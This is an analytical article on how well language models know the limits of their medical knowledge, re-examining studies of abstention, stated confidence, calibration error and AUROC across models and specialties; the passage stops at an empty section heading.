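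Most of the questions are numeric. One is whether dysuria, or painful urination, occurs in more than 54%, between 5% and 54%, or less than 5% of female patients. The cut-offs depend on how the figures for that type of question are spread across the graph, so they have no clinical meaning. A model could choose the wrong range even if it has learned that a symptom is fairly common. The other questions, called semantic in the paper, are about things like the most common subtypes of dementia and can have several right answers.

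Each model answered the same 24,542 questions, 22,000 of them numeric, at a temperature of zero.

| | Claude 3 Opus | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Numeric questions, answer rate | 63.66% | 96.4% |
| Numeric questions, accuracy when answering | 61.29% | 56.74% |
| Semantic questions, answer rate | 91.3% | 98.3% |
| Semantic questions, accuracy when answering | 68.7% | 68.4% |

These figures come from the paper's text because its main results table has several results for numeric questions in the wrong cells. The text gives Claude 3's answer rate on semantic questions as 94.62%, but the counts beside it (2,320 of 2,542) work out to 91.3%.

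On the 100 numeric questions that six physicians and medical students also answered, both models scored well below the human average of about 80%. Claude 3 averaged 64.3% with the "I do not know" option and 59.3% without it, and GPT-4 averaged 55.8% and 53.3%. The difference between the two conditions was not statistically significant for either model. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47%.

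Claude 3's lead on the 22,000 numeric questions comes largely from the questions it declined. On the 13,867 questions that both models answered, Claude 3 was right 61.2% of the time and GPT-4 59.5%. By subtraction, GPT-4 also answered 7,348 questions that Claude 3 declined, and it got 51.5% of them right. So Claude 3 tended to decline questions that were harder, at least for GPT-4. This is modest evidence that its abstentions were related to its knowledge.

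### What the correlations can show

Across the disciplines with more than 200 questions, Spearman's correlation between answer rate and accuracy was 0.12 for Claude 3 (P = .69) and 0.43 for GPT-4 (P = .13). Avnat and colleagues interpret these figures as contradicting the theory that confidence reflects expertise, but in their abstract they make only the weaker claim that whether a model answers or abstains does not reliably predict its accuracy when it answers.

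The P value is the probability of getting a correlation at least this strong by chance if there were no real link. A high P value means that the researchers did not detect a link, which is different from showing that there isn't one. How much it counts against a link depends on the number of disciplines, and these P values imply about 14. A rough 95% interval for a correlation ρ over *F* fields comes from converting it to

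*z* = ½ ln((1 + ρ) / (1 − ρ))

which has a standard error of about 1/√(*F* − 3), or 0.30 here. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives −0.44 to 0.61 for Claude 3 and −0.13 to 0.78 for GPT-4. The data are therefore compatible with no link, with a fairly strong positive one and, for Claude 3, with a moderately negative one. With 14 disciplines a correlation has to reach about 0.54 to be significant at the usual 5% level. If the true value were 0.5, a study of this size would miss it more than half the time.

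GPT-4 also declined only 785 of the 22,000 numeric questions (about 3.6%), so its answer rate could not vary much. A few more or fewer abstentions could move a discipline several places in the ranking, because Spearman's correlation treats a gap of half a percentage point the same as a gap of 20 points.

The study's preprint, *Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical vs. Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2024), gives the number of correct and attempted answers in each discipline, which allows a rough comparison of answer rate and accuracy. GPT-4 answered nearly every question, so its number of attempts approximates the number of questions asked.

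| Discipline | Claude 3's attempts per 100 by GPT-4 | Claude 3's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neoplastic disease (tumours) | 75 | 68.7% | 53.5% |
| Endocrine system | 69 | 59.4% | 59.0% |
| Infectious disease | 67 | 61.7% | 57.9% |
| Nervous system | 67 | 60.4% | 55.5% |
| Respiratory system | 64 | 59.2% | 56.3% |
| Genitourinary system | 64 | 57.8% | 54.1% |
| Digestive system | 63 | 60.3% | 58.4% |

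Claude 3 had both its highest answer rate and its highest accuracy on questions about tumours. Across these seven disciplines, the rank correlation between its answer rate and accuracy is 0.57, far above the published 0.12. With only seven disciplines, the higher figure could easily be due to chance, but the difference shows how much the result depends on which disciplines are included.

Claude 3's accuracy is between 57.8% and 61.7% in all of these disciplines except tumours. The lowest figure has a margin of error of about ±3.4 points, so the order of the disciplines is partly noise. Such noise pulls a correlation towards zero, even if the underlying link is strong.

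The type of question also affected both measures. On incidence questions, which ask how often new cases of a disease occur, Claude 3 attempted 88% as many as GPT-4 and got 55% of its answers right. On sensitivity questions, which ask how often people with a disease have a given finding, it attempted 60% as many as GPT-4 and got 64% right. A discipline with more sensitivity questions would therefore tend to have a lower answer rate and higher accuracy, regardless of what Claude 3 knew about it.

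Each model also seems to have been biased towards certain answers. On numeric questions with three ranges, Claude 3 was right 81% of the time when the middle range was correct, but only 37% of the time when the highest was. GPT-4 was right 48% of the time when the middle range was correct, and 64% of the time when either of the others was. If the middle range was correct unusually often in questions about tumours, that alone could explain why Claude 3 did best there and GPT-4 did worst. This is a guess, but worth checking before treating accuracy by discipline as a measure of expertise.

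### Accuracy on the questions a model chose

The main problem is that accuracy here covers only the questions a model attempted, so it does not measure domain knowledge. Adding more disciplines would not fix this.

Suppose a model takes a test in two fields. It knows its exact chance *p* of being right on every question and answers whenever *p* is above 0.5, the threshold that applies when the penalty for a wrong answer equals the reward for a right one.

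| | Field A | Field B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with *p* = 0.9 | 80% | 40% |
| Questions with *p* = 0.4 | 20% | 60% |
| Answer rate | 80% | 40% |
| Accuracy when answering | 90% | 90% |
| Accuracy with forced answers | 80% | 60% |

The model knows more in field A and answers twice as often there, as it should if it has perfect self-knowledge. But its accuracy when answering is the same in both fields, because it declines all the questions that would have lowered it. The same holds with more fields of this kind. If a share *s* of a field's questions have *p* = 0.9, the answer rate is *s* and the accuracy with forced answers is 0.4 + 0.5*s*, but the accuracy when answering is always 0.9. A study using the method of Avnat and colleagues would therefore find no correlation between answer rate and accuracy beyond chance.

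The example is extreme because *p* takes only two values. With a wider spread, a weaker field would usually have more questions just above the threshold, which would lower its accuracy when answering. For example, if *p* can be 0.95, 0.6 or 0.3, a field with 60%, 20% and 20% of its questions at those levels has an answer rate of 80% and an accuracy when answering of 86%. A weaker field with 20%, 40% and 40% has an answer rate of 60% and an accuracy when answering of 72%. Answer rate and accuracy would therefore usually be somewhat correlated across fields, so finding no correlation is slight evidence against self-knowledge.

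The correlation between answer rate and accuracy on answered questions could also be negative. If *p* is 0.6 on every question in one field, the model answers all of them and gets 60% right. If *p* is 0.9 on half the questions in another field and 0.2 on the rest, it answers half and gets 90% of those right. If forced to answer every question, it would score 60% in the first field and 55% in the second, so answer rate ranks the two fields correctly, while accuracy on answered questions reverses their order.

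*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) studies the general case of classifiers that abstain when their confidence is below a threshold. A classifier's accuracy on the cases it answers in a group depends on how its confidence is distributed over its right and wrong answers for that group. Raising the threshold usually improves overall accuracy, but it can raise or lower accuracy in the group where the classifier does worst.

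Something like this selection may have happened in the medical data. The preprint's counts also divide the questions by how common the disease is.

| Prevalence of the disease | Claude 3's attempts per 100 by GPT-4 | Claude 3's accuracy | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 68 | 60.5% | 58.7% |
| Medium | 64 | 63.8% | 56.2% |
| Low | 57 | 64.4% | 53.2% |

GPT-4, which answered almost everything, did worse on rarer diseases. Claude 3 answered fewer questions about rarer diseases but was more accurate on those it did answer. It probably also knew less about rare diseases, and declined many of the questions it would have got wrong. Confirming this would require making it answer the questions it declined, because a habit of choosing the middle range might produce the same pattern.

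Statisticians know this problem from studies of discrimination. Comparing how often borrowers from two groups repay their loans can mislead as a test of whether a bank is biased. The bank has already rejected the applicants it thought too risky, so the repayment rates depend on how risk is distributed in each group as well as on the bank's standard. Simoiu, Corbett-Davies and Goel (2016) show in *The Problem of Infra-marginality in Outcome Tests for Discrimination* that the rates can differ even if the bank treats everyone alike. They applied the same test to 4.5 million police stops in North Carolina and found that it could mislead in practice. To address this, they estimated the decision threshold and the distribution of risk together.

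### A test that would settle it

Language models allow a simpler remedy, because a researcher can make a model answer the questions it declined. The researcher gives the model the same questions twice, once with an option to abstain and once without. The first run measures the answer rate in each field, and the second measures domain knowledge by the model's accuracy on all the questions in that field. The rank correlation between answer rate and accuracy across fields tests whether the model answers more often in the fields it knows better.

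The test would need about 30 fields to have an 80% chance of detecting a true correlation of 0.5. Each field would need several hundred questions, with the same mix of question types. The questions would also have to be hard enough to reveal differences in the model's knowledge between fields.

Avnat and colleagues came close to this design when they gave both models their 100-question set with and without the "I do not know" option. If Claude 3 declined about the same share of those questions as in the main test, its scores imply that it would have got roughly half of the declined ones right, compared with 64% of those it answered. But 100 questions are far too few to divide by discipline.

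A model can also be much better than that at choosing which questions to decline. *Cross-Agent Learning Signals Enable Coordinated Role-Decomposed LLM Training* (2026) describes a version of Qwen3-8B trained to abstain when the documents it retrieves don't contain the answer. It was right on 54% of the questions it chose to answer, but on only 11% of those it declined and was then made to answer.

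Adding an "I don't know" option may change a model's other answers. In *CLEAR*, Guo, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested 17 models on medical questions and found that the presence of this option increased the number of wrong selections. A researcher should therefore check whether the model's answers to the questions it attempts are the same with and without the option.

Counting declined questions as errors can't replace forcing the model to answer, because it makes answer rate and accuracy correlate even for a model without any self-knowledge. Jackson and colleagues define accuracy this way in AA-Omniscience, which has 42 topics, enough for a good test across fields. Suppose a model would be right 70% of the time in every field if it answered every question, but it declines questions at random, 20% of them in one field and 60% in another. Its accuracy over all questions is 56% in the first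 field and 28% in the second, so it appears to know the first field better.

### Newer models

Avnat and colleagues cite scores of 80.0% for GPT-4 and 83.6% for Claude 3 Opus, both long superseded, on the Japanese medical licensing exam. *Textbook-level medical knowledge in large language models* reports more than 95% for GPT-5, Grok 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since overtaken. With scores that high in every subject, an ordinary exam would no longer distinguish a model's strong disciplines from its weak ones.

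Nobody seems to have repeated the comparison across disciplines with newer models that are forced to answer. The nearest medical study, *How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), tested 23 models on 2,501 clinical questions with and without an option to abstain, and did not let the models reason first. Most of the models used the option poorly. The study pooled results over six datasets instead of comparing disciplines, so it doesn't test the across-fields claim.

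Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) compare medical specialties in *Unanimously Wrong* and find that the share of questions answered did not simply follow the error rate. However, they built their system on small models, with about 8 billion parameters, and added a rule for when it should abstain. The rule depends on how the system's repeated answers came to agree, so the result provides little evidence about when a model would decline to answer by itself.

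*Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* (2026) offers some evidence on how question difficulty affects abstention. Physicians and models graded other people's answers and could decline to give a verdict. Physicians declined more often on harder questions. GPT-5 Nano's abstentions never fell as difficulty rose, but the other models did not consistently show this pattern. Grading an answer is a different task from producing one, though both require recognizing the limits of one's own knowledge.

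A replication would now be more informative with models that often abstain, because their answer rates could vary widely between fields. In *Arctic Questions, Missing Answers*, Wilcox, Gao and colleagues (2026) gave eight recent models 194 questions from Arctic research. When the right answer was among the options, ChatGPT 5.6 Terra never abstained, so its answer rate could not have varied between fields. Three Claude models abstained 36–49% of the time, and ChatGPT Astra abstained 63% of the time.

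Safety filters may also distort the answer rates of newer models. *Safety-Filter Fallback on Consumer Health Questions* notes that Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 with classifiers that detect requests about biology, chemistry or cybersecurity and pass them to an older model. It also cites a test of 250 neurosurgery questions with images, in which one model declined 40.8% and another attempted them all. A repeat of the study would have to record which model produced each reply and count blocked questions, like other policy refusals, separately from "I do not know".

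## Stated confidence across models and medical specialties

GPT-4 answered nearly every question in the study by Avnat and colleagues, so its answer rate was of little use for comparisons. A model that almost never abstains will still state its confidence if asked, and medical researchers have compared stated confidence with accuracy across models and across medical specialties.

### Comparing models

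*Benchmarking the Confidence of Large Language Models in Answering Clinical Questions* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 models on 655 licensing-exam questions in internal medicine, obstetrics and gynaecology, psychiatry, paediatrics and general surgery. GPT-4 reworded each question twice without changing its clinical content, bringing the total to 1,965. Each model had to answer every question and divide 100% of its confidence among the four options.

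Accuracy and confidence had a correlation of −0.40 across models (P = .001), so the more accurate models tended to be less confident. GPT-4o answered 74% of the questions correctly with an average confidence of 63%. Qwen2-7B, a small open model, answered 46% correctly with a confidence of 76%.

The P value of .001 overstates the evidence for this correlation. With 12 models, a correlation of −0.40 would have a P value of about .20. A P value of .001 fits about 60 data points, one for each model in each specialty, and the paper does describe a correlation across both models and fields. But those 60 points are not independent, since a model that states high confidence in psychiatry will probably do so in surgery too. Omar and colleagues also give a single accuracy and confidence for each model. Those 12 pairs have a correlation of −0.43, with a P value of about .17 and a rough 95% interval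 from −0.80 to 0.20, so the data are compatible with either a strong inverse link or none.

Much of the inverse pattern comes from two groups of models that seem to have used the confidence scale differently. Five models, including the three most accurate, averaged between 57% and 70% confidence, while the other seven averaged between 75% and 87%. Within each group, the more accurate models tended to be more confident, with correlations of 0.84 in the first group and 0.47 in the second. This is only weak evidence, because the groups are tiny and it is easy to find a convenient dividing line after seeing the data.

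In the one case that allows a comparison, extra training on medical text did not bring a model's confidence closer to its accuracy. Llama OpenBio, a version of Llama 3 70B tuned on medical text, was four points less accurate than the original model but 21 points more confident.

A larger comparison found no link in either direction between accuracy and stated confidence. *Self-Reported Confidence of Large Language Models in Gastroenterology* (Naderi, Safavi-Naini et al., 2025) tested 48 models on 300 questions from a self-assessment exam for gastroenterologists and asked them to rate their confidence from 0 to 10. Across the 44 rows of its main table, accuracy runs from 30% to 82% while average confidence stays between 8.0 and 9.6, and the correlation between the two is −0.08. Some models have separate rows for use through a website and through a programming interface, so there are fewer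 than 44 independent cases. Still, accuracy varies enough that a strong link should have been visible.

Every model was more confident than it was accurate, even though 138 of the questions came with images that the models did not see.

Eight models appear in both studies, and their confidence changed much more than their accuracy:

| Model | Accuracy, five specialties | Confidence, five specialties | Accuracy, gastroenterology | Confidence, gastroenterology |
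|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 63% | 74% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 74% | 70% | 74% | 86% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 72% | 69% | 70% | 85% |
| GPT-4 | 66% | 84% | 67% | 90% |
| Llama 3 70B | 63% | 57% | 55% | 84% |
| Qwen2-72B | 58% | 58% | 57% | 91% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 51% | 84% | 54% | 88% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48% | 80% | 43% | 85% |

GPT-4o looks underconfident by 11 points in one study and overconfident by 15 in the other. The most likely cause is how the researchers asked for its confidence, though the questions also differed and the model versions may have too. A model that must divide 100% among four options has to put 37% on the other three if it gives its top answer 63%, whereas a rating from 0 to 10 doesn't require it to consider the other options. Naderi and colleagues also suspect that their prompt, which told the model to act as an expert, encouraged overconfidence.

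Confidence varied just as little in *Performance of the Large Language Models*, a study of the Chinese nurse licensing exam. Four models each rated their confidence at 8 or more for 94% to 99% of their answers, although they got between 32 and 86 of the 237 questions wrong. The least accurate model was also slightly the least confident, the opposite of what Omar and colleagues found. Average stated confidence did not show which of the 2024 models knew more medicine, and there is only weak evidence that the less knowledgeable models were more confident.

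### Comparing specialties

Average confidence varied so little among the gastroenterology models that differences in their expected calibration error (ECE) mostly reflected differences in accuracy. If a model is overconfident at every confidence level, its ECE equals its average confidence minus its accuracy. For o1-preview, the most accurate model, this gives 0.915 − 0.816 = 0.099, close to the published ECE of 0.100. For Llama 2 13B, it gives 0.889 − 0.331 = 0.558, which matches the published ECE. o1-preview was slightly more confident than Llama 2 13B but had a lower ECE because it answered many more questions correctly.

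A model can look well calibrated in a specialty without adjusting its confidence to its accuracy there. If it states 95% confidence in every answer, its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero in a specialty where it is right 95% of the time and 0.20 in one where it is right 75% of the time.

Boie and colleagues tested six models on 100 questions in each of 20 specialties. Averaged over the models, expected calibration error (ECE) ranged from 0.041 for skin to 0.141 for social and preventive medicine. Accuracy was highest for skin and lowest for social and preventive medicine. The models may have been about equally confident in every specialty, which could explain this pattern.

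The models were systematically overconfident in social and preventive medicine, so their confidence fell less than their accuracy, if it fell at all. Boie and colleagues compared specialties by expected calibration error (ECE) and accuracy, not by average confidence, so their comparison doesn't test whether models are more confident in the specialties they know better. They suggest that dermatology may be better represented in training data and that preventive medicine questions may have more debatable answers. If the answers are debatable, some of the apparent overconfidence would come from the answer key. The study did not control for the difficulty or style of the questions.

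The low end of the range, an ECE of 0.041, is also close to what chance would produce, so it may involve little real miscalibration. If a perfectly calibrated model is right 90% of the time, its accuracy on 100 questions will differ from its confidence by about 2.4 points on average. ECE averages the sizes of such gaps across bins, so gaps in opposite directions don't cancel out. If the 100 questions are split equally among four bins, the model's expected ECE is about 0.05.

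When comparing the six models, a useful baseline is the ECE each would have had by always stating 100%, which equals its error rate.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | ECE if it always stated 100% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.6% | 0.060 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 0.063 | 0.089 |
| GPT-5-mini | 88.6% | 0.091 | 0.114 |
| GPT-5-nano | 84.6% | 0.092 | 0.154 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 90.4% | 0.094 | 0.096 |
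| GPT-4o | 85.7% | 0.127 | 0.143 |

Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the best calibrated model, with the lowest expected calibration error (ECE), but ranked third in accuracy. Its ECE was only 0.003 lower than GPT-5's, a negligible difference given that each model's ECE typically varied by 0.02 or more between specialties. Gemini 2.5 was nearly as accurate as GPT-5, but its ECE almost equaled its error rate, so it must have stated close to 100% confidence on nearly every question.

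Boie and colleagues conclude that calibration improved with size within the GPT-5 family, but the larger model's lower ECE may come from its accuracy. GPT-5-nano, the smallest of the three, had an ECE 40% below the always-100% figure (last column), compared with 29% for GPT-5 and 20% for GPT-5-mini.

The wording of the request may have added to the differences between companies' models, because the models had to rate the "uncertainty" of their answers on a scale where 100 meant definitely certain.

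Discrimination may vary by specialty too. Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, gave ten open models 1,810 questions from 11 clinical fields. Sampling consistency did best of the several signals they compared over all the questions, ahead of stated confidence and token probabilities, so they used it to compare fields. They measured it by sampling ten answers to each question and computing the entropy of the options chosen. Their results by specialty are therefore based on how much a model's answers vary, and stated confidence might show a different pattern.

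In a separate test, GPT-4.1 was about equally accurate in clinical laboratory science (93%) and clinical psychology (94%), but its AUROC was 0.71 in the first and 0.95 in the second. The psychology set had only 106 questions, so the higher AUROC is based on about seven wrong answers. Among the open models, the smallest, Llama 3.2 3B, had the best AUROC in obstetrics and gynaecology, although it answered only about half of those questions correctly. Some larger models made fewer errors but were more consistent when they were wrong, which made their errors harder to detect.

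The results for speech-language pathology are best set aside, because there is probably an error in the answer key or the scoring. Every model scored between 27% and 35%, little better than guessing, although the strongest ones scored above 80% in every other field. GPT-4.1 had an accuracy of 31% and an AUROC of 0.50, but the average of its ECE and Brier score was 0.016. Those figures are incompatible, because at that accuracy, a model whose confidence does not separate right answers from wrong ones has a Brier score of about 0.21 even when it is perfectly calibrated.

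The type of question can matter more than the specialty. DeepSeek-R1-70B, a reasoning model, scored between 83% and 89% in the six common specialties, but its scores by question type ranged from 63% on procedures and operations to 86% on diagnostic tests. Models were generally worse at separating right from wrong answers on the harder types. OpenBioLLM, the medically tuned model that Omar and colleagues also tested, was the most accurate on procedures, at about 72%, but had the worst calibration and discrimination on them. Models could therefore look poorly calibrated in a specialty because its exam has many questions about procedures.

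### Asking a model for its weak subjects

A user could ask a model which subjects it is weak in instead of collecting its confidence in each answer. Yin and colleagues did this with 18 models and 20 MMLU subjects, which included anatomy and clinical knowledge but were mostly sciences, mathematics or engineering. The models predicted their accuracy without seeing any of their own results.

For *F* subjects, with *p̂* for the predicted accuracy in a subject and *p* for the actual one, the errors in overall level and in the pattern across subjects are

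level error = (1 / *F*) × Σ (*p̂* − *p*)

shape error = (1 / *F*) × Σ |(*p̂* − mean *p̂*) − (*p* − mean *p*)|

Suppose a model scores 90% in anatomy and 50% in toxicology. If it predicts 70% and 30%, its level error is −20 points because both predictions are 20 points too low, but its shape error is zero because it correctly predicts a score 40 points lower in toxicology. If it predicts 70% for both, its level error is zero because the average is right, but its shape error is 20 points and the predictions don't help in choosing between the subjects.

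Each 50-question session has only two or three answers per subject, which adds a lot of noise to the shape error. If a model's true accuracy in a subject is 90% and it answers two questions, its score can only be 0%, 50% or 100%, so even a correct prediction of 90% will miss that score by 16 points on average. Pooling all 50 sessions gives a fairer comparison. The errors in the table are in percentage points, and the last column shows the shape error from predicting the same accuracy for every subject.

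| Model | Accuracy | Level error, pooled | Shape error, single sessions | Shape error, pooled | Shape error of a flat prediction, pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 92.8% | −5.6 | 10.6 | 4.2 | 5.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 90.4% | −22.0 | 12.9 | 7.5 | 5.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 92.8% | −68.0 | 10.3 | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-3-8B | 57.7% | −1.1 | 25.9 | 12.9 | 13.0 |

Pooling cuts these shape errors by 40% to 60%, but the predictions still contain little information about subjects. Only five of the 18 models did better than a flat prediction, and one of those, GPT-5.5, did so by less than a point.

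A model's predictions can have a larger error than a flat prediction even when their order is right, because exaggerating a real difference counts as an error. If the true accuracies are 90% and 80%, predicting 90% and 50% gives a shape error of 15 points, compared with 5 for a flat prediction. So the result shows that the predicted differences were mostly inaccurate, but they could still be related to the real ones.

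The test may also be too easy to show whether the strongest models' confidence reflects their knowledge. Even the pooled figures use only 25 different questions per subject, which the models answered repeatedly. A model with a true accuracy of 93% in every subject would still have scores that differed from their average by about four points, because of which questions were in the set. GPT-5.5's scores differed by 5.1 points, so it had few real weaknesses for its confidence to predict.

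DeepSeek-V4-Pro's shape error equals that of a flat prediction, so it seems to have predicted roughly 25%, the score expected from guessing among four options, for every subject. This probably explains its large level error. The prompt asked for an estimate "without any interaction history or task outcomes", and the model may have responded as if it had no basis for one. When Yin and colleagues asked the same model about ten categories of MMLU-Pro, a harder test, it predicted 86% on average and scored 86%.

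GPT-5.5 did worse than that at ordering the MMLU-Pro categories. It predicted its lowest scores in engineering (68%) and physics (70%) and its highest in psychology and business (82% each). It then answered all 15 physics questions correctly, but only 12 of 15 in psychology and 12 of 15 in business. In the health category, six of eight models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, predicted their scores to within five percentage points. Neither result is precise, because each category had only 15 questions and a single answer changes the score by almost seven points.

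Models' predictions of their own accuracy would have been no better for comparing models than their confidence in single answers. Across the 18 models, the correlation between average predicted accuracy on the 20 MMLU subjects and actual accuracy is about 0.07. All ten models that scored above 85% predicted lower accuracy than they achieved, and seven of the other eight predicted higher accuracy.

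Models estimate their accuracy much better when they are shown a record of their own results. Yin and colleagues gave three models a history of 398 questions they had answered, each marked right or wrong, and asked for their accuracy by subject. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro were off by about one point or less on average, while the small Qwen2.5-7B was off by 17. But when 30% of the marks were wrong, GPT-5.5's average error rose to 29 points. Testing a model on questions with known answers is therefore a better way to find its weak subjects than asking it.

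### Changes since the 2024 models

Newer models have improved more clearly in their confidence about single answers, which Yin and colleagues also recorded. Mistral-7B, a small model from 2024, got 58.4% of its answers wrong and had an ECE of 0.582, so it must have stated almost 100% confidence every time. Claude Opus 4.7 got 9.6% wrong and had an ECE of 0.022, less than a quarter of the 0.096 that constant certainty would give. GPT-5.5 got 7.2% wrong and had an ECE of 0.032. DeepSeek-V4-Pro had an ECE of 0.047 on single answers even though its predictions for the same subjects were 68 points too low. Fairly good calibration on single answers therefore doesn't ensure that a model describes its general abilities accurately.

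Part of the fall in ECE comes from higher accuracy, as it did in gastroenterology. To isolate the rest, one needs models with similar accuracy on the same questions, and *ConfidenceBench* (2026) includes some:

| Model | Accuracy | ECE |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.141 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 69.4% | 0.198 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 69.0% | 0.096 |

Claude Opus 4.6 was 1.5 points more accurate than Claude Opus 4.5 and had half the ECE. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had half the ECE of Gemini 2.5 Pro at nearly the same accuracy. Because accuracy differed so little in both comparisons, the lower ECE must come from more realistic stated confidence. A human tester still had a lower ECE than any of the models.

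The medical results support the same conclusion, but with less certainty. On the questions that Boie and colleagues used, GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) was only 11% lower than it would have been if the model had always stated 100% confidence. The equivalent reduction for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 47%.

Newer models are not always better calibrated. In *ConfidenceBench*, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was right 55% of the time and had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.344, the highest of the models listed. Claude Sonnet 4, released the year before, had similar accuracy (58%) but half the calibration error.

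## Stated confidence on right and wrong medical answers

Someone reading a single medical answer needs to know whether the model would have sounded less sure if the answer had been wrong. In Omar and colleagues' comparison of 12 models, average stated confidence was only a few points higher on right answers than on wrong ones. Confidence can still distinguish right answers from wrong ones well when the average gap is small, so AUROC, which measures how well it does this, is the better measure. Several medical studies report AUROC, some for more than one signal.

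### Exam questions with lettered options

Bentegeac and colleagues recorded stated confidence and token probability on the same 2,522 exam questions. Their nine models are from 2023 and 2024, so the figures are now dated. The models usually stated their confidence in multiples of five. Typical stated confidence ranged from 90 for Llama 3.1 70B to 100 for GPT-3.5, and it stayed above 80 whether the answer was right or wrong.

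| Model | AUROC, stated confidence | AUROC, token probability |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.70 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.58 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.61 | 0.82 |
| Phi-3-Medium | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.56 | 0.76 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.60 | 0.74 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.70 |

In every model, token probability predicted whether answers were right better than stated confidence did. Bentegeac and colleagues conclude that stated confidence "failed to predict" whether answers were right. That is fair for GPT-3.5, where the best cutoff, 98, kept 95% of the right answers but also 91% of the wrong ones. It seems too harsh for GPT-4o, which was right 95% of the time when it stated more than 92 and 79% of the time below that.

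The published rates also allow an estimate of how much checking each signal would save. About 38% of GPT-4o's answers fell below the cutoff for stated confidence, and they included 74% of its errors. With token probability, the doubtful group was smaller, at about 28% of answers, and included 87% of the errors. A doctor who checked only the doubtful answers would do less work and miss half as many mistakes. (Both figures are slightly flattering, because the researchers chose the cutoffs on the same questions.)

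Token probability was still a poor guide to the chance that an answer was right. GPT-4's typical token probability rounded to 100%, although the model got roughly a fifth of the questions wrong. The best cutoff for separating GPT-4o's right answers from its wrong ones also rounded to 100%, so even an answer at 99% might have been suspect.

Both signals worked better in the more accurate models. Bentegeac and colleagues suggest that a model with good knowledge of the subject puts nearly all its probability on one option, while an uncertain model spreads it over several. The signal can be weakest where a model has the least knowledge. On mainland China's licensing exam, where the smallest models scored lower, the AUROC of token probability fell to 0.56 for Phi-3-Mini and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B.

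The choice of tokens also matters. Perplexity, a measure of how improbable all the tokens in a reply were, did worse than the probability of the answer letter alone. For Llama 3.1 70B, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.77, compared with 0.84 for the answer letter. Most of the reply was a fixed template, so its tokens carried little information about the medical question.

The gap between the two signals also appears in at least one newer small model. On non-medical questions, *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* reports an AUROC of 0.55 for Gemma 3 4B's stated confidence and 0.70 for the spread of its token probabilities.

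*Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) tested recent models on specialist exam questions and case descriptions, taking the probability of the selected answer as the measure of confidence. Microsoft-Decision-1 had an AUROC of 0.81 despite being badly overconfident, with an ECE of 0.33. GPT-6 Sol, with medium reasoning, gave only one answer that disagreed with the key, with a probability below 0.9. This is encouraging, but one error is too few to judge how well a model's probabilities identify its errors in general.

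### Open questions about diagnosis and treatment

A patient's question usually has no lettered options, so the answer takes several tokens and its token probability is harder to interpret. *Towards Reliable Medical LLMs* gives the example of a patient with stomach pain, nausea and a slight fever. The model answered "appendicitis" in three tokens, with probabilities of 0.32, 0.97 and nearly 1.

The average of those probabilities is 76%, but their product, which is the probability of the whole word, is about 31%. The first token decided the diagnosis, and the other two completed the spelling. Ten of 15 repeated answers were also "appendicitis", for a consistency of 67%, and the model's stated confidence was 60%. A reader could therefore take the model's confidence in this diagnosis to be 31%, 60%, 67% or 76%, depending on the measure.

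Sampling consistency was generally the best signal on open questions in models from 2023 and 2024. Researchers compared the signals in GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 2 70B and Llama 3 70B, using 418 exam questions with the options removed, 200 published hospital cases and 105 specially written scenarios. Physicians graded the answers. To measure consistency, the researchers drew 15 answers to each question and either had GPT-4 count how many agreed or used another program to score how similar they were in meaning. The table shows the AUROC of the better consistency measure.

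| Model | Diagnosis | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.77 | 0.68 |
| GPT-4 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.77 | 0.56 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.68 | 0.75 |

Stated confidence and token probability often scored below 0.70. Sampling consistency did best except for Llama 3 on diagnosis, where stated confidence did best, and Llama 2 on treatment, where token probability did best.

In GPT-4 and Llama 3, stated confidence separated right from wrong answers better than token probability did. Bentegeac and colleagues found the reverse on lettered questions. The difference in question format probably explains much of this disagreement. The researchers summarised each answer by the average or the lowest of its token probabilities, and the appendicitis example shows how an average can be misleading. Most prompts also told the models to reason before answering, and the answer may be nearly fixed by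 the end of the reasoning.

The signals mostly worked better for diagnosis than for treatment. A treatment question often has several partly acceptable answers, so a model may vary its reply without being wrong, or settle on a reasonable drug that isn't the one in the answer key.

Scoring similarity of meaning best separated right answers from wrong ones, but nearly all the scores lay between 0.8 and 1. Converting them into usable probabilities would require questions with known answers. GPT-4's count of matching answers separated right from wrong slightly less well but needed less correction.

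Asking a chatbot the same question again may expose an unstable guess, but it won't expose a mistake the model makes every time. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, o1, Gemini and DeepSeek-R1 gave consistent answers to hard clinical problems despite low accuracy, so confidence based on consistency was too high. Smaller models were less accurate and even more overconfident.

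### A negative correlation and a high AUROC

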